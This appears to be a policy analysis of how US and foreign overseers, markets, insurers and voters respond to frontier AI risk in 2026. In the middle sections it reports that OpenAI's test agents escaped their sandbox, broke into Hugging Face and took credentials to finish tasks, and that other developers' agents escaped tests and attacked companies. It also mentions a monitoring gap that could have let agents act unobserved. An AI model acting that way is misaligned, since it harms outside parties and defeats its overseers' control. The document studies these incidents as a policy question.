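Ferguson's position is especially awkward because he chairs the FTC, one of the few agencies that might be able to enforce the Accord, since it can sue a company that deceives the public by breaking its promises. He now also helps lead a group that reports to the president, who has been able to dismiss him at will since the Supreme Court's rulings in June. Ferguson would have little protection if the president wanted to overlook a broken promise and he disagreed.

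At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI's risks. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. The Force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate delay in reporting incidents. By the White House's account, however, they discussed no new laws or rules, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

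Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the Accord together, but five weeks later Cairncross was out of office. DiMolfetta's *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (2026) connects his removal to technology failures. In Inquisitr's *Sean Cairncross exits cyber director role* (2026), some sources called the departure amicable and others said that he had lacked the credentials for the job. Neither the outages nor his credentials had anything to do with the decision to silence CAISI, so these accounts do not show that he was held accountable for it. His removal also means that an agency that depends on one official's support can lose it suddenly.

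The Justice Department has set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. The law firm Bracewell explains in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an AI investigation, bring charges or settle a case. They do not appear to need its approval. Bracewell still expects notification to slow investigations, and notes that it gives companies' lawyers another place to argue for their clients. That could help an innocent company correct a prosecutor's mistake, but it could also help a well-connected company escape a sound case.

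On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date.

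Outsiders may be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they would learn little from that about how the company's models will behave. A company that chooses and pays its auditor may also prefer a lenient one. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

### Pressure on Europe and the American states

The EU AI Office's staff work for the European Commission, not the American president, but he can threaten the Commission with tariffs, which may change what it wants from the office. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to object to the code of practice that the office was preparing for general-purpose models. That August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies.

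The Commission published the code in July 2025 despite the letter. In November, it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU later agreed to delay those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

American pressure may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. In the summer of 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The Commission published its proposal five days before Lutnick told European ministers that they would have to change their digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

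The postponement also left the main duties on frontier developers in place. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed on schedule a year later. If the AI Office found a serious breach by a large American developer and the Commission dropped the case during a tariff dispute, that would be much stronger evidence of political pressure than a delay that European companies had wanted anyway.

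The evidence of pressure on UK AISI is weaker. In February 2025 the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Some critics saw an attempt to please the new American president, while ministers said they wanted to concentrate on crime and national security. Neither explanation implies that anyone altered a test result, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

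The British technology secretary could punish the AI Security Institute, because the government funds it and no statute protects it. The secretary also wants American investment, which could be a motive to do so. But the government presents Britain as a leader in AI security, so it benefits when the institute finds real weaknesses, at least while they are in other countries' models.

The federal government opposes state officials but does not oversee them. In January 2026 the Justice Department formed a unit to challenge state AI laws in court, and its new task force has absorbed that unit. The federal government cannot dismiss California's elected attorney general, but a successful lawsuit could invalidate the law he enforces. In the model's terms, the regulator can lose even though φ may be low, because pressure on an official is only one way to change a policy.

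### Have AI companies captured their overseers?

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others.

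The interviews are a good guide to where to look for influence, but they record what experts believed, which does not prove that a company influenced a decision. Proven influence would be capture only if the companies gained at the public's expense.

In the Fable affair, a warning from Amazon led to the shutdown of Anthropic's models within about a day, which shows how much influence information from one company can have. It isn't clear that Amazon gained from this. It had invested heavily in Anthropic and had reason to want Fable to succeed, so it may have been reporting a danger as any responsible partner would.

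CAISI's treatment is also hard to explain as capture by the developers it tests. The week Trump signed his order, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more money and responsibilities, but the White House restricted CAISI anyway. Stigler might answer that an established company can benefit from official testing because a new rival would find the cost harder to bear. OpenAI may also have preferred CAISI, whose staff it knew, to security agencies that could delay its releases. Either motive would be self-interested, but that wouldn't make the request bad for the public.

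People from the industry have held government posts too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, warned as the president's AI adviser that overzealous testing would slow companies down. He left that post earlier in 2026 but sits on Trump's technology advisory council, apparently the same council that is writing the Force's report on risks. His advice was consistent with both the interests of technology investors and a sincere belief that rules do more harm than good. The president may have chosen him because he already shared that belief.

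A government that excluded everyone with ties to AI developers would lose much of its expertise, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned by building one. UK AISI's technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took pay cuts to join. Paul Christiano, who leads CAISI's work on AI safety, used to work at OpenAI. An agency can keep such people from working on their former employers' models, which loses less expertise than excluding them from the agency.

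The Accord comes closer to what the experts feared, because it leaves the companies largely to police themselves. As with California's privacy law, whether the public lost depends on what the Accord is compared with. It offers little next to binding rules and public test results, but it adds auditors and deadlines that would be missing without an agreement.

The companies' role in that outcome is also uncertain. OpenAI had asked to report dangerous incidents to the federal government, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had promoted outside evaluators, although developers can limit what those evaluators see. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, instead supported Trump in rejecting a slowdown. Drafts of the Accord would help settle this by showing whether the companies removed stricter terms or the White House never proposed any.

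## What markets and accidents tell AI developers and their overseers

Cooper and Kovacic compared regulators with markets, and the troubles of the agencies that oversee AI are only half of that comparison. A slow, badly informed regulator could still correct errors sooner than the market if the market hardly corrects them at all.

### Errors that customers notice

A business that pays for an AI model soon finds out if the model writes bad code, and it can switch to a rival. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win a larger market share. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's this year, partly because of its popular coding tool. Cooper and Kovacic expected this kind of correction.

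Customers are worse at catching errors they cannot check. Riedenstein (2025) writes in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that OpenAI confirmed factual errors in about one in ten ChatGPT-5 responses. Someone who knows the subject may spot the error, but people often ask because they don't know it.

An AI's error may also harm someone who wasn't using it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million over an AI-written search summary. The company alleges that the summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River puts its lost sales in 2024 at $25 million. The people who read the summary lost nothing by it, and some may still believe it. If the allegation is true, the error exposed Google to a greater risk from a lawsuit than from losing users.

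Some harmful customers also bring in revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue for the first nine months. Many of these customers may be rivals using Claude's answers to train their own models, which hurts Anthropic more than the public. But when a customer uses Claude to hurt other people, Anthropic loses revenue by stopping them.

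### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computers. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, describes how agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were looking for data that would help them finish their tests, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, and they obtained a limited set of data and several login credentials. Hugging Face contained the break-in.

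Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in which their agents escaped controlled tests and attacked companies, though nobody reported damage.

Refusing to buy ChatGPT would not have protected Hugging Face, just as refusing to buy gasoline does not protect a household near a refinery. What happened to OpenAI's business afterwards is therefore some evidence of whether markets punish a developer for harming outsiders.

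### Sales, funding and share prices

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by about half, to $10 billion, in the quarter that began in July. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT's paying customers increased slightly to about 100 million, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. These figures show no sign of customers leaving in large numbers.

These figures do not come from a public filing. The Wall Street Journal saw investor documents, The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on one unnamed person, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the figures, according to CNA's *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion*.

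An earlier figure is more doubtful. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion a year at the end of September, a number Axios had taken from unnamed sources. If September's sales ran at that rate, they were about $5.8 billion, which leaves $4.2 billion for July and August together. September's revenue would then have been almost triple the average for those two months. The $70 billion may include contracts that OpenAI had not yet billed, or it may be wrong.

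Even if revenue did rise by half, we can't conclude that customers ignored the break-in, because sales might otherwise have risen more. Anthropic, whose accounts are on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is a rough comparison. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives its second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion, and the nine-month total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) implies about $17 billion for the third, a rise of 46 per cent. The two companies would then have grown at similar rates. But Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies, so the comparison wouldn't show any sales that both companies lost because of the break-ins.

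OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but reportedly raised half that amount. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the first $11 billion arrived by 6 November. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* relays a CNBC report that the round came to $15 billion. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from OpenAI about the round. The reported valuation of $1.25 trillion is still 47 per cent above the one OpenAI announced in March. Nairametrics attributes the smaller target to doubts about the enormous sums going into AI infrastructure. Some investors may also have worried about rogue agents, though none of these reports mentions it.

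Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November by selling shares to the public at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they ended the first day just over $97, although US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. The prospectus had warned buyers, in the first of its 88 risk factors, that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed".

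The buyers may have judged the danger correctly and still found the shares attractive, because shareholders lose nothing when a company harms other people and doesn't have to pay for it.

Anthropic's founders have some protection from shareholders who want them to hurry. They jointly hold a share that controls 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a promise by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to take as long as necessary over safety. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. The founders' votes can't protect them from those rivals, and would make the founders hard to remove if they became reckless.

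### What insurers charge for

Insurers can charge careless AI developers more, so that taking risks costs them money even before anything goes wrong. To set prices, some insurers simulate how often a model makes mistakes. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, likens this to an audit.

However, the policies are small. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. If the insurer has a 1 per cent chance each year of paying the full amount, a fair premium before costs and profit is $500,000. OpenAI takes in that much about every seven minutes, based on its reported third-quarter revenue. Even a safety discount that wiped out the premium would be trivial compared with the cost of monitoring OpenAI's most capable models. The company says this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power those models use.

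George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and fear that many claims will arrive at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, quoted by AI Central, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from the failure of one widely used model.

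Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than twenty. If the businesses all use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but a $20 million reserve is enough only in the first. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

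Some insurers would rather not cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policies for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected that these would cause disputes and said it would advise clients to buy elsewhere. Stewarts reports that few cyber policies exclude attacks by AI so far, so a victim's own insurer may have to pay. The developer's insurer is less likely to pay, because the agent did its damage on someone else's computers. Unless the victim or its insurer then recovers the money from the developer, other buyers of cyber insurance will bear the cost through their premiums.

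David Sacks, the venture capitalist and former White House adviser, has suggested that insurers could strengthen the White House Accord by refusing in some cases to cover executives for lawsuits over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. This would give executives a personal reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing it down.

### Why OpenAI paused

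In August OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for two weeks and tightened their isolation from the internet. Profile reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold after those two weeks, while the company checked the new safeguards with smaller-scale training and testing. In September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

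Also in late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI still launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October.

OpenAI says it paused because of what its agents had done. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company calling offline training "the responsible approach", given the current state of research and monitoring. A company can make that judgment without any rule requiring it. OpenAI has a written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, but in the quoted explanation OpenAI doesn't say whether the policy required either pause.

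Customers had little reason to demand a pause because they could keep using the existing models, though large businesses may have complained privately. OpenAI was about to ask investors for $30 billion, and some may have wanted proof that it was careful, while others may have wanted the next model on sale. Staff may also have pressed their managers. Employees of AI companies have warned publicly about the technology, but nobody has published evidence that they influenced these decisions.

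Government pressure is plausible too. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several AI companies and a White House review of how liability law applies to them. The law firm connects the increased pressure with the break-ins, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Associated Press linked the September pause to agents that had probed American government websites, which officials were unlikely to ignore. The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable in June had also shown OpenAI what the administration could do, even if officials never threatened it in writing.

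A pause after a break-in is consistent with all of these explanations. Internal records showing who first asked for each pause, and what they feared would happen without it, would help distinguish between them.

Whoever prompted the pauses, OpenAI received feedback within weeks, much faster than most regulators do. It tightened isolation in August, but this first correction was incomplete, and a model reached the internet in September. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found flaws it had not known about. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, had found others in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

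### What ten quiet years prove

OpenAI learned from accidents that did little damage. A regulator who has to guard against a rare disaster may get no such lesson. Suppose that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance of getting through ten years without one is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

A regulator who neglects the danger for a decade will therefore probably leave with a clean record, as will one who worked hard to reduce it. A president who serves four years has a 96 per cent chance of a term without an accident.

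To rule out a yearly risk of 1 per cent at the 95 per cent level, we would need a quiet period so long that it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time if the risk really were that high. The number of years, n, must satisfy 0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of none in ten years | Quiet years needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | About 30 |
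| 1% | 90% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 99% | About 3,000 |

Someone who starts by thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent should still give the higher figure a 48 per cent chance after ten years without an accident. Combining the records of five similar developers would shorten the wait from 300 years to 60, but only if their risks were independent and did not change over time. Developers replace their models every few months, so a safe year with an old model may be weak evidence about the risk from its successor.

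### Learning from near-misses and tests

Near-misses are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. If one escape in a hundred ends in disaster, a 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster means about one escape a year. Three years without an escape would then be about as informative as 300 years without a disaster. But nobody knows how many escapes there are for each disaster, and the ratio will change as models become more capable.

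The count also depends on how hard people look. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number may reflect better searching as much as worse behaviour, and a regulator who punished every reported escape would discourage developers from searching. American aviation encourages reporting instead. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

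Tests are faster still, and can take only days. If an agent attempts a task 300 times without escaping, its chance of escaping per attempt is probably below 1 per cent under those conditions. But if customers run the agent a million times, a chance just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 escapes. Showing that the chance is probably below one in a million would take about three million attempts without an escape. The agent may also behave differently with customers than in tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and that a certificate issued one day may not fit a system that changes the next.

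Fewer people learn from results that are kept private. If five developers each have one near-miss every five years and tell nobody, each can dismiss its own as a fluke, even though the industry averages one a year. When a test result is secret, insurers can't use it to set premiums and rivals can't use it to fix the same weakness. Outsiders also can't tell whether a regulator who allowed a model's release had good evidence for doing so. The public lost this ability, among other things, when the White House stopped CAISI's reports.

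In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) wants independent institutes to test models before and after release and publish their methods and results, so that other researchers can check companies' claims. She notes that METR already publishes its findings but depends on developers for model access and computing credits.

Some details of a security flaw have to stay secret until a fix is available. During its autumn tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. After OpenAI disclosed the flaw, Brotli's developers released corrected versions and published a record of it.

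### Private regulators that compete

If competition corrects firms quickly, it might do the same for regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer or user covered by the law would have to hire one of these companies as its regulator. The government would audit the private regulators, which would compete to invent better and cheaper ways of supervising. Clark works at Anthropic, which could become a customer of these regulators.

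This could work well for payment fraud, because a bank's losses would soon expose a bad private regulator. It would work less well for the disaster with a 1 per cent yearly chance, because even a useless regulator would have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Developers could meanwhile choose the most lenient regulator, as banks can by changing their charters. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, and it would need much of the expertise it had hoped to buy to do so. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach won't suit every circumstance.

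In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system. A developer that met the standards of a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. The protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also removes lawsuits that might have shown that one of these bodies was too lenient. The protection would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because no customer had misused a model.

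Legislators have taken up similar ideas, including licensed verifiers in the draft Great American AI Act and a registry of AI auditors in California. A licence or registry can exclude unqualified people, but whether it also discourages leniency depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Under a bill Anthropic has drafted, developers might pay the evaluators' salaries, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a Politico report. The evaluators would work under the Commerce Department. Only a federal court could halt a model, and only if there were an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to 50 people.

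Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers a single body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the SEC supervises. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering such a plan. In December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed it among ideas under discussion and argued that Congress should create an expert public agency instead.

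With only one examining body, developers could not choose a lenient examiner, but the body would also have no competitors pushing it to improve. The arrangement would not keep politics out, because the president can probably now dismiss the SEC's commissioners, who would supervise the new body if it copied FINRA exactly.

### The example of the credit-rating agencies

The history of credit ratings gives a reason to doubt all of these schemes. Before 2008, the companies that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

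Competition may have made credit ratings worse. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' corporate bond ratings became more favourable and predicted defaults less well. Investors would have preferred accurate ratings, but the companies issuing the bonds chose the agency.

The payments may not fully explain the faulty ratings. The agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and the ratings might have contained the same error even if investors had paid for them. A public AI regulator could make a similar mistake even if it took no money from developers.

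FINRA guards against the conflict of interest by having more public members than industry representatives on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations paper raises the concern that the public members may acquire conflicts of their own over time. It proposes that AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment and not fund anyone who decides what counts as safe.

Companies could also pay for audits without choosing the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there usually hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The auditors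 reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Nobody can measure a 1 per cent chance of disaster again a week later, as an inspector can with a chimney's emissions. But a second evaluator could repeat tests of how easily users get around a model's safeguards or how often its agents leave their permitted environment. The two evaluators could take turns, as state and federal bank examiners do, so that a bias in either one's results would show up within a few rounds.

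## What elections and legislatures tell the overseers of AI

Voters who cannot test an AI model themselves can still vote against politicians who neglect to have it tested. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted in their first national election since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. President Trump's party clearly lost, but it is much less clear that voters were rejecting his AI policy, or that the agencies overseeing AI developers will act differently because of the result.

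### Two funding networks

AI companies and their investors paid for both sides of the campaign over regulation. Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules, and Leading the Future supports those who want lighter federal ones. Scripps News found in federal election records that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee raised. Leading the Future received $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz.

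A Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit compares their results, counted while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future looks more successful, but many of its candidates held safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of its 48 candidates had a 98 per cent chance of winning without its help and the other 8 had an even chance. It could expect about 43 winners even if its money changed no votes. If Public First's 17 candidates all had an even chance, it could expect 8 or 9. On these assumptions, Leading the Future did slightly worse than expected and Public First slightly better. A researcher measuring either network's effect would need an estimate of each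 candidate's chances before the money arrived.

Even if a candidate backed by the network wins, they may not support its aims. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

The networks' best-known contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, in which Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. One primary cannot show how much either group's spending affected the vote, but other legislators may have taken the result as a warning. Unlike Stigler's legislator who refuses to do an industry favours, Bores had rich defenders, though much of their money came from another company in the same industry.

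Leading the Future also lost support because it won that primary. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In the autumn the network spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

### What the exit polls asked

NBC, CBS, CNN, the Associated Press and two other news organisations planned to share one voter survey this year, according to *2026 United States elections* on Kris Yotam's wiki. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) puts the sample at about 80,000 voters. If NBC and CBS report similar figures from it, that is not independent confirmation, because both are using the same data.

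News reports paraphrased the questions as follows.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What was your top concern? | Economy 39%, democracy 32%, immigration 14%, health care 8%, foreign policy 4%, crime 3% |
| How much did data centres, or AI and data centres, matter to your vote for Congress? | Crucial 23%, major factor 33% |
| Would you support or oppose a new data centre in your community? | Oppose 76% |
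| Will AI help or hurt society? | Hurt: 58% in Ohio, 56% in Texas, 55% in Mississippi |

The top concerns reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) add up to 100 per cent without AI, so voters apparently could not choose it. Other polls included AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 1 per cent of voters named AI and data centres as their most important issue. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked AI and data centres tenth of eleven issues.

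The question about how much the issue mattered is harder to interpret. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes it as a question about data centres, while Cato describes it as covering both AI and data centres. If Cato is right, voters angry about a noisy data centre could have given the same answer as voters afraid of rogue agents.

A voter may also call an issue crucial and still vote as she always does, so the exit poll doesn't show whether AI and data centres changed any votes. In a hypothetical electorate of 100, 56 people might call the issue a crucial or major factor without any of them changing sides. If 3 of those 56 instead switched from the Republican to the Democrat, the gap between the parties would move by 6 points.

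### Three readings of the vote

Some people read the election as a vote against the AI industry. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler call the result a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. They point to winners such as Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who campaigned on his record of supporting state AI laws. Bores told them that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". He had lost five months earlier after the industry spent money against him, and many others who read the election this way also campaign for stricter rules.

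Another reading is that voters were reacting more to the president and the economy than to AI. CBS News reported that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump and that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a coalition united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts AI at "maybe the fourth or fifth" most significant driver of the vote. That is his estimate, not a survey result, but he wants much stricter AI policy and so has no obvious reason to play the issue down.

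Cato's account suggests that voters were reacting to data centres rather than to unsafe models. It argues that local measures on data centres were the closest AI came to being on the ballot. Twenty-one of those that passed were in Ohio, ranging from outright bans to zoning requirements. In The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, survey researchers count 40 victories in 41 such votes. In August they had also asked 1,000 Americans to explain their views in their own words. Concern for the environment came up in 28 per cent of the answers, quality of life in 15 per cent, distrust of AI and its industry in 13 per cent and utility costs in 10 per cent.

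These answers support Cato's view that model safety was not the main complaint, though electricity bills weren't either. But the issues are hard to separate. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also oppose data centres near their homes. Some of them may have had no way to vote against AI except by voting against a data centre.

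### What would separate them

In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), taken before the Hugging Face break-in, 1 per cent of voters chose AI as their top issue. The October figure was under 1 per cent, so there is no sign that the break-in led more voters to choose AI, but the two polls offered different lists of issues to different people. A better survey would interview the same people several times and ask about data centres, jobs and dangerous models separately.

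Comparing districts could also help explain why Republicans lost ground. If voters were reacting to data centres, Republicans should have lost more ground in districts where a company had proposed one than in similar districts where no company had. A uniform swing would be evidence against that explanation, but researchers could not use it to separate anger at the AI industry from anger at the president, because both are national. To separate the two, they could compare Republicans who had accepted the industry's money with similar Republicans who had not. They could also show voters fictional candidates and randomly vary the candidates' views on AI.

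In the survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. The issue may have won Democrats votes, or people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted the state to be the centre of AI development, but PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that he paused data centre construction during the campaign. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only", and campaigners found that the state was still issuing some permits. Abbott lost, perhaps because voters did not believe him or because they were voting about something else. Still, the prospect of an election led him to change his policy within months on something people could see for themselves.

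### From the ballot to the testing centre

Voters who object to a data centre can press their city council or governor, who can refuse the permit. Those worried about unsafe models can influence CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, only through a president who was not on the ballot and cannot run again. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, he is like a mayor in her last term, who follows her own judgment whatever voters think. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad, which does not suggest that the result had changed his mind about data centres.

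The new Congress convenes in January 2027, and the president can veto what it passes. Democrats need 4 Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they need 11 Republican senators and, on the present count, 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes but that a strong one would struggle to survive a veto. Opponents of regulation only have to stop a bill at one of these points, so a few friendly legislators may be worth the money to Leading the Future even after a bad election.

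While the centre's test results are secret, voters also cannot judge how its overseers respond to them. Voters in 2026 knew about the break-ins mainly because the companies disclosed them.

### Congress asks about CAISI

When the centre, then called CAISI, stopped publishing research in June, legislators in both parties learned of it from the press, much as McCubbins and Schwartz would have expected. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, printed his letter of 30 June asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that published findings help researchers and help companies avoid unsafe Chinese models.

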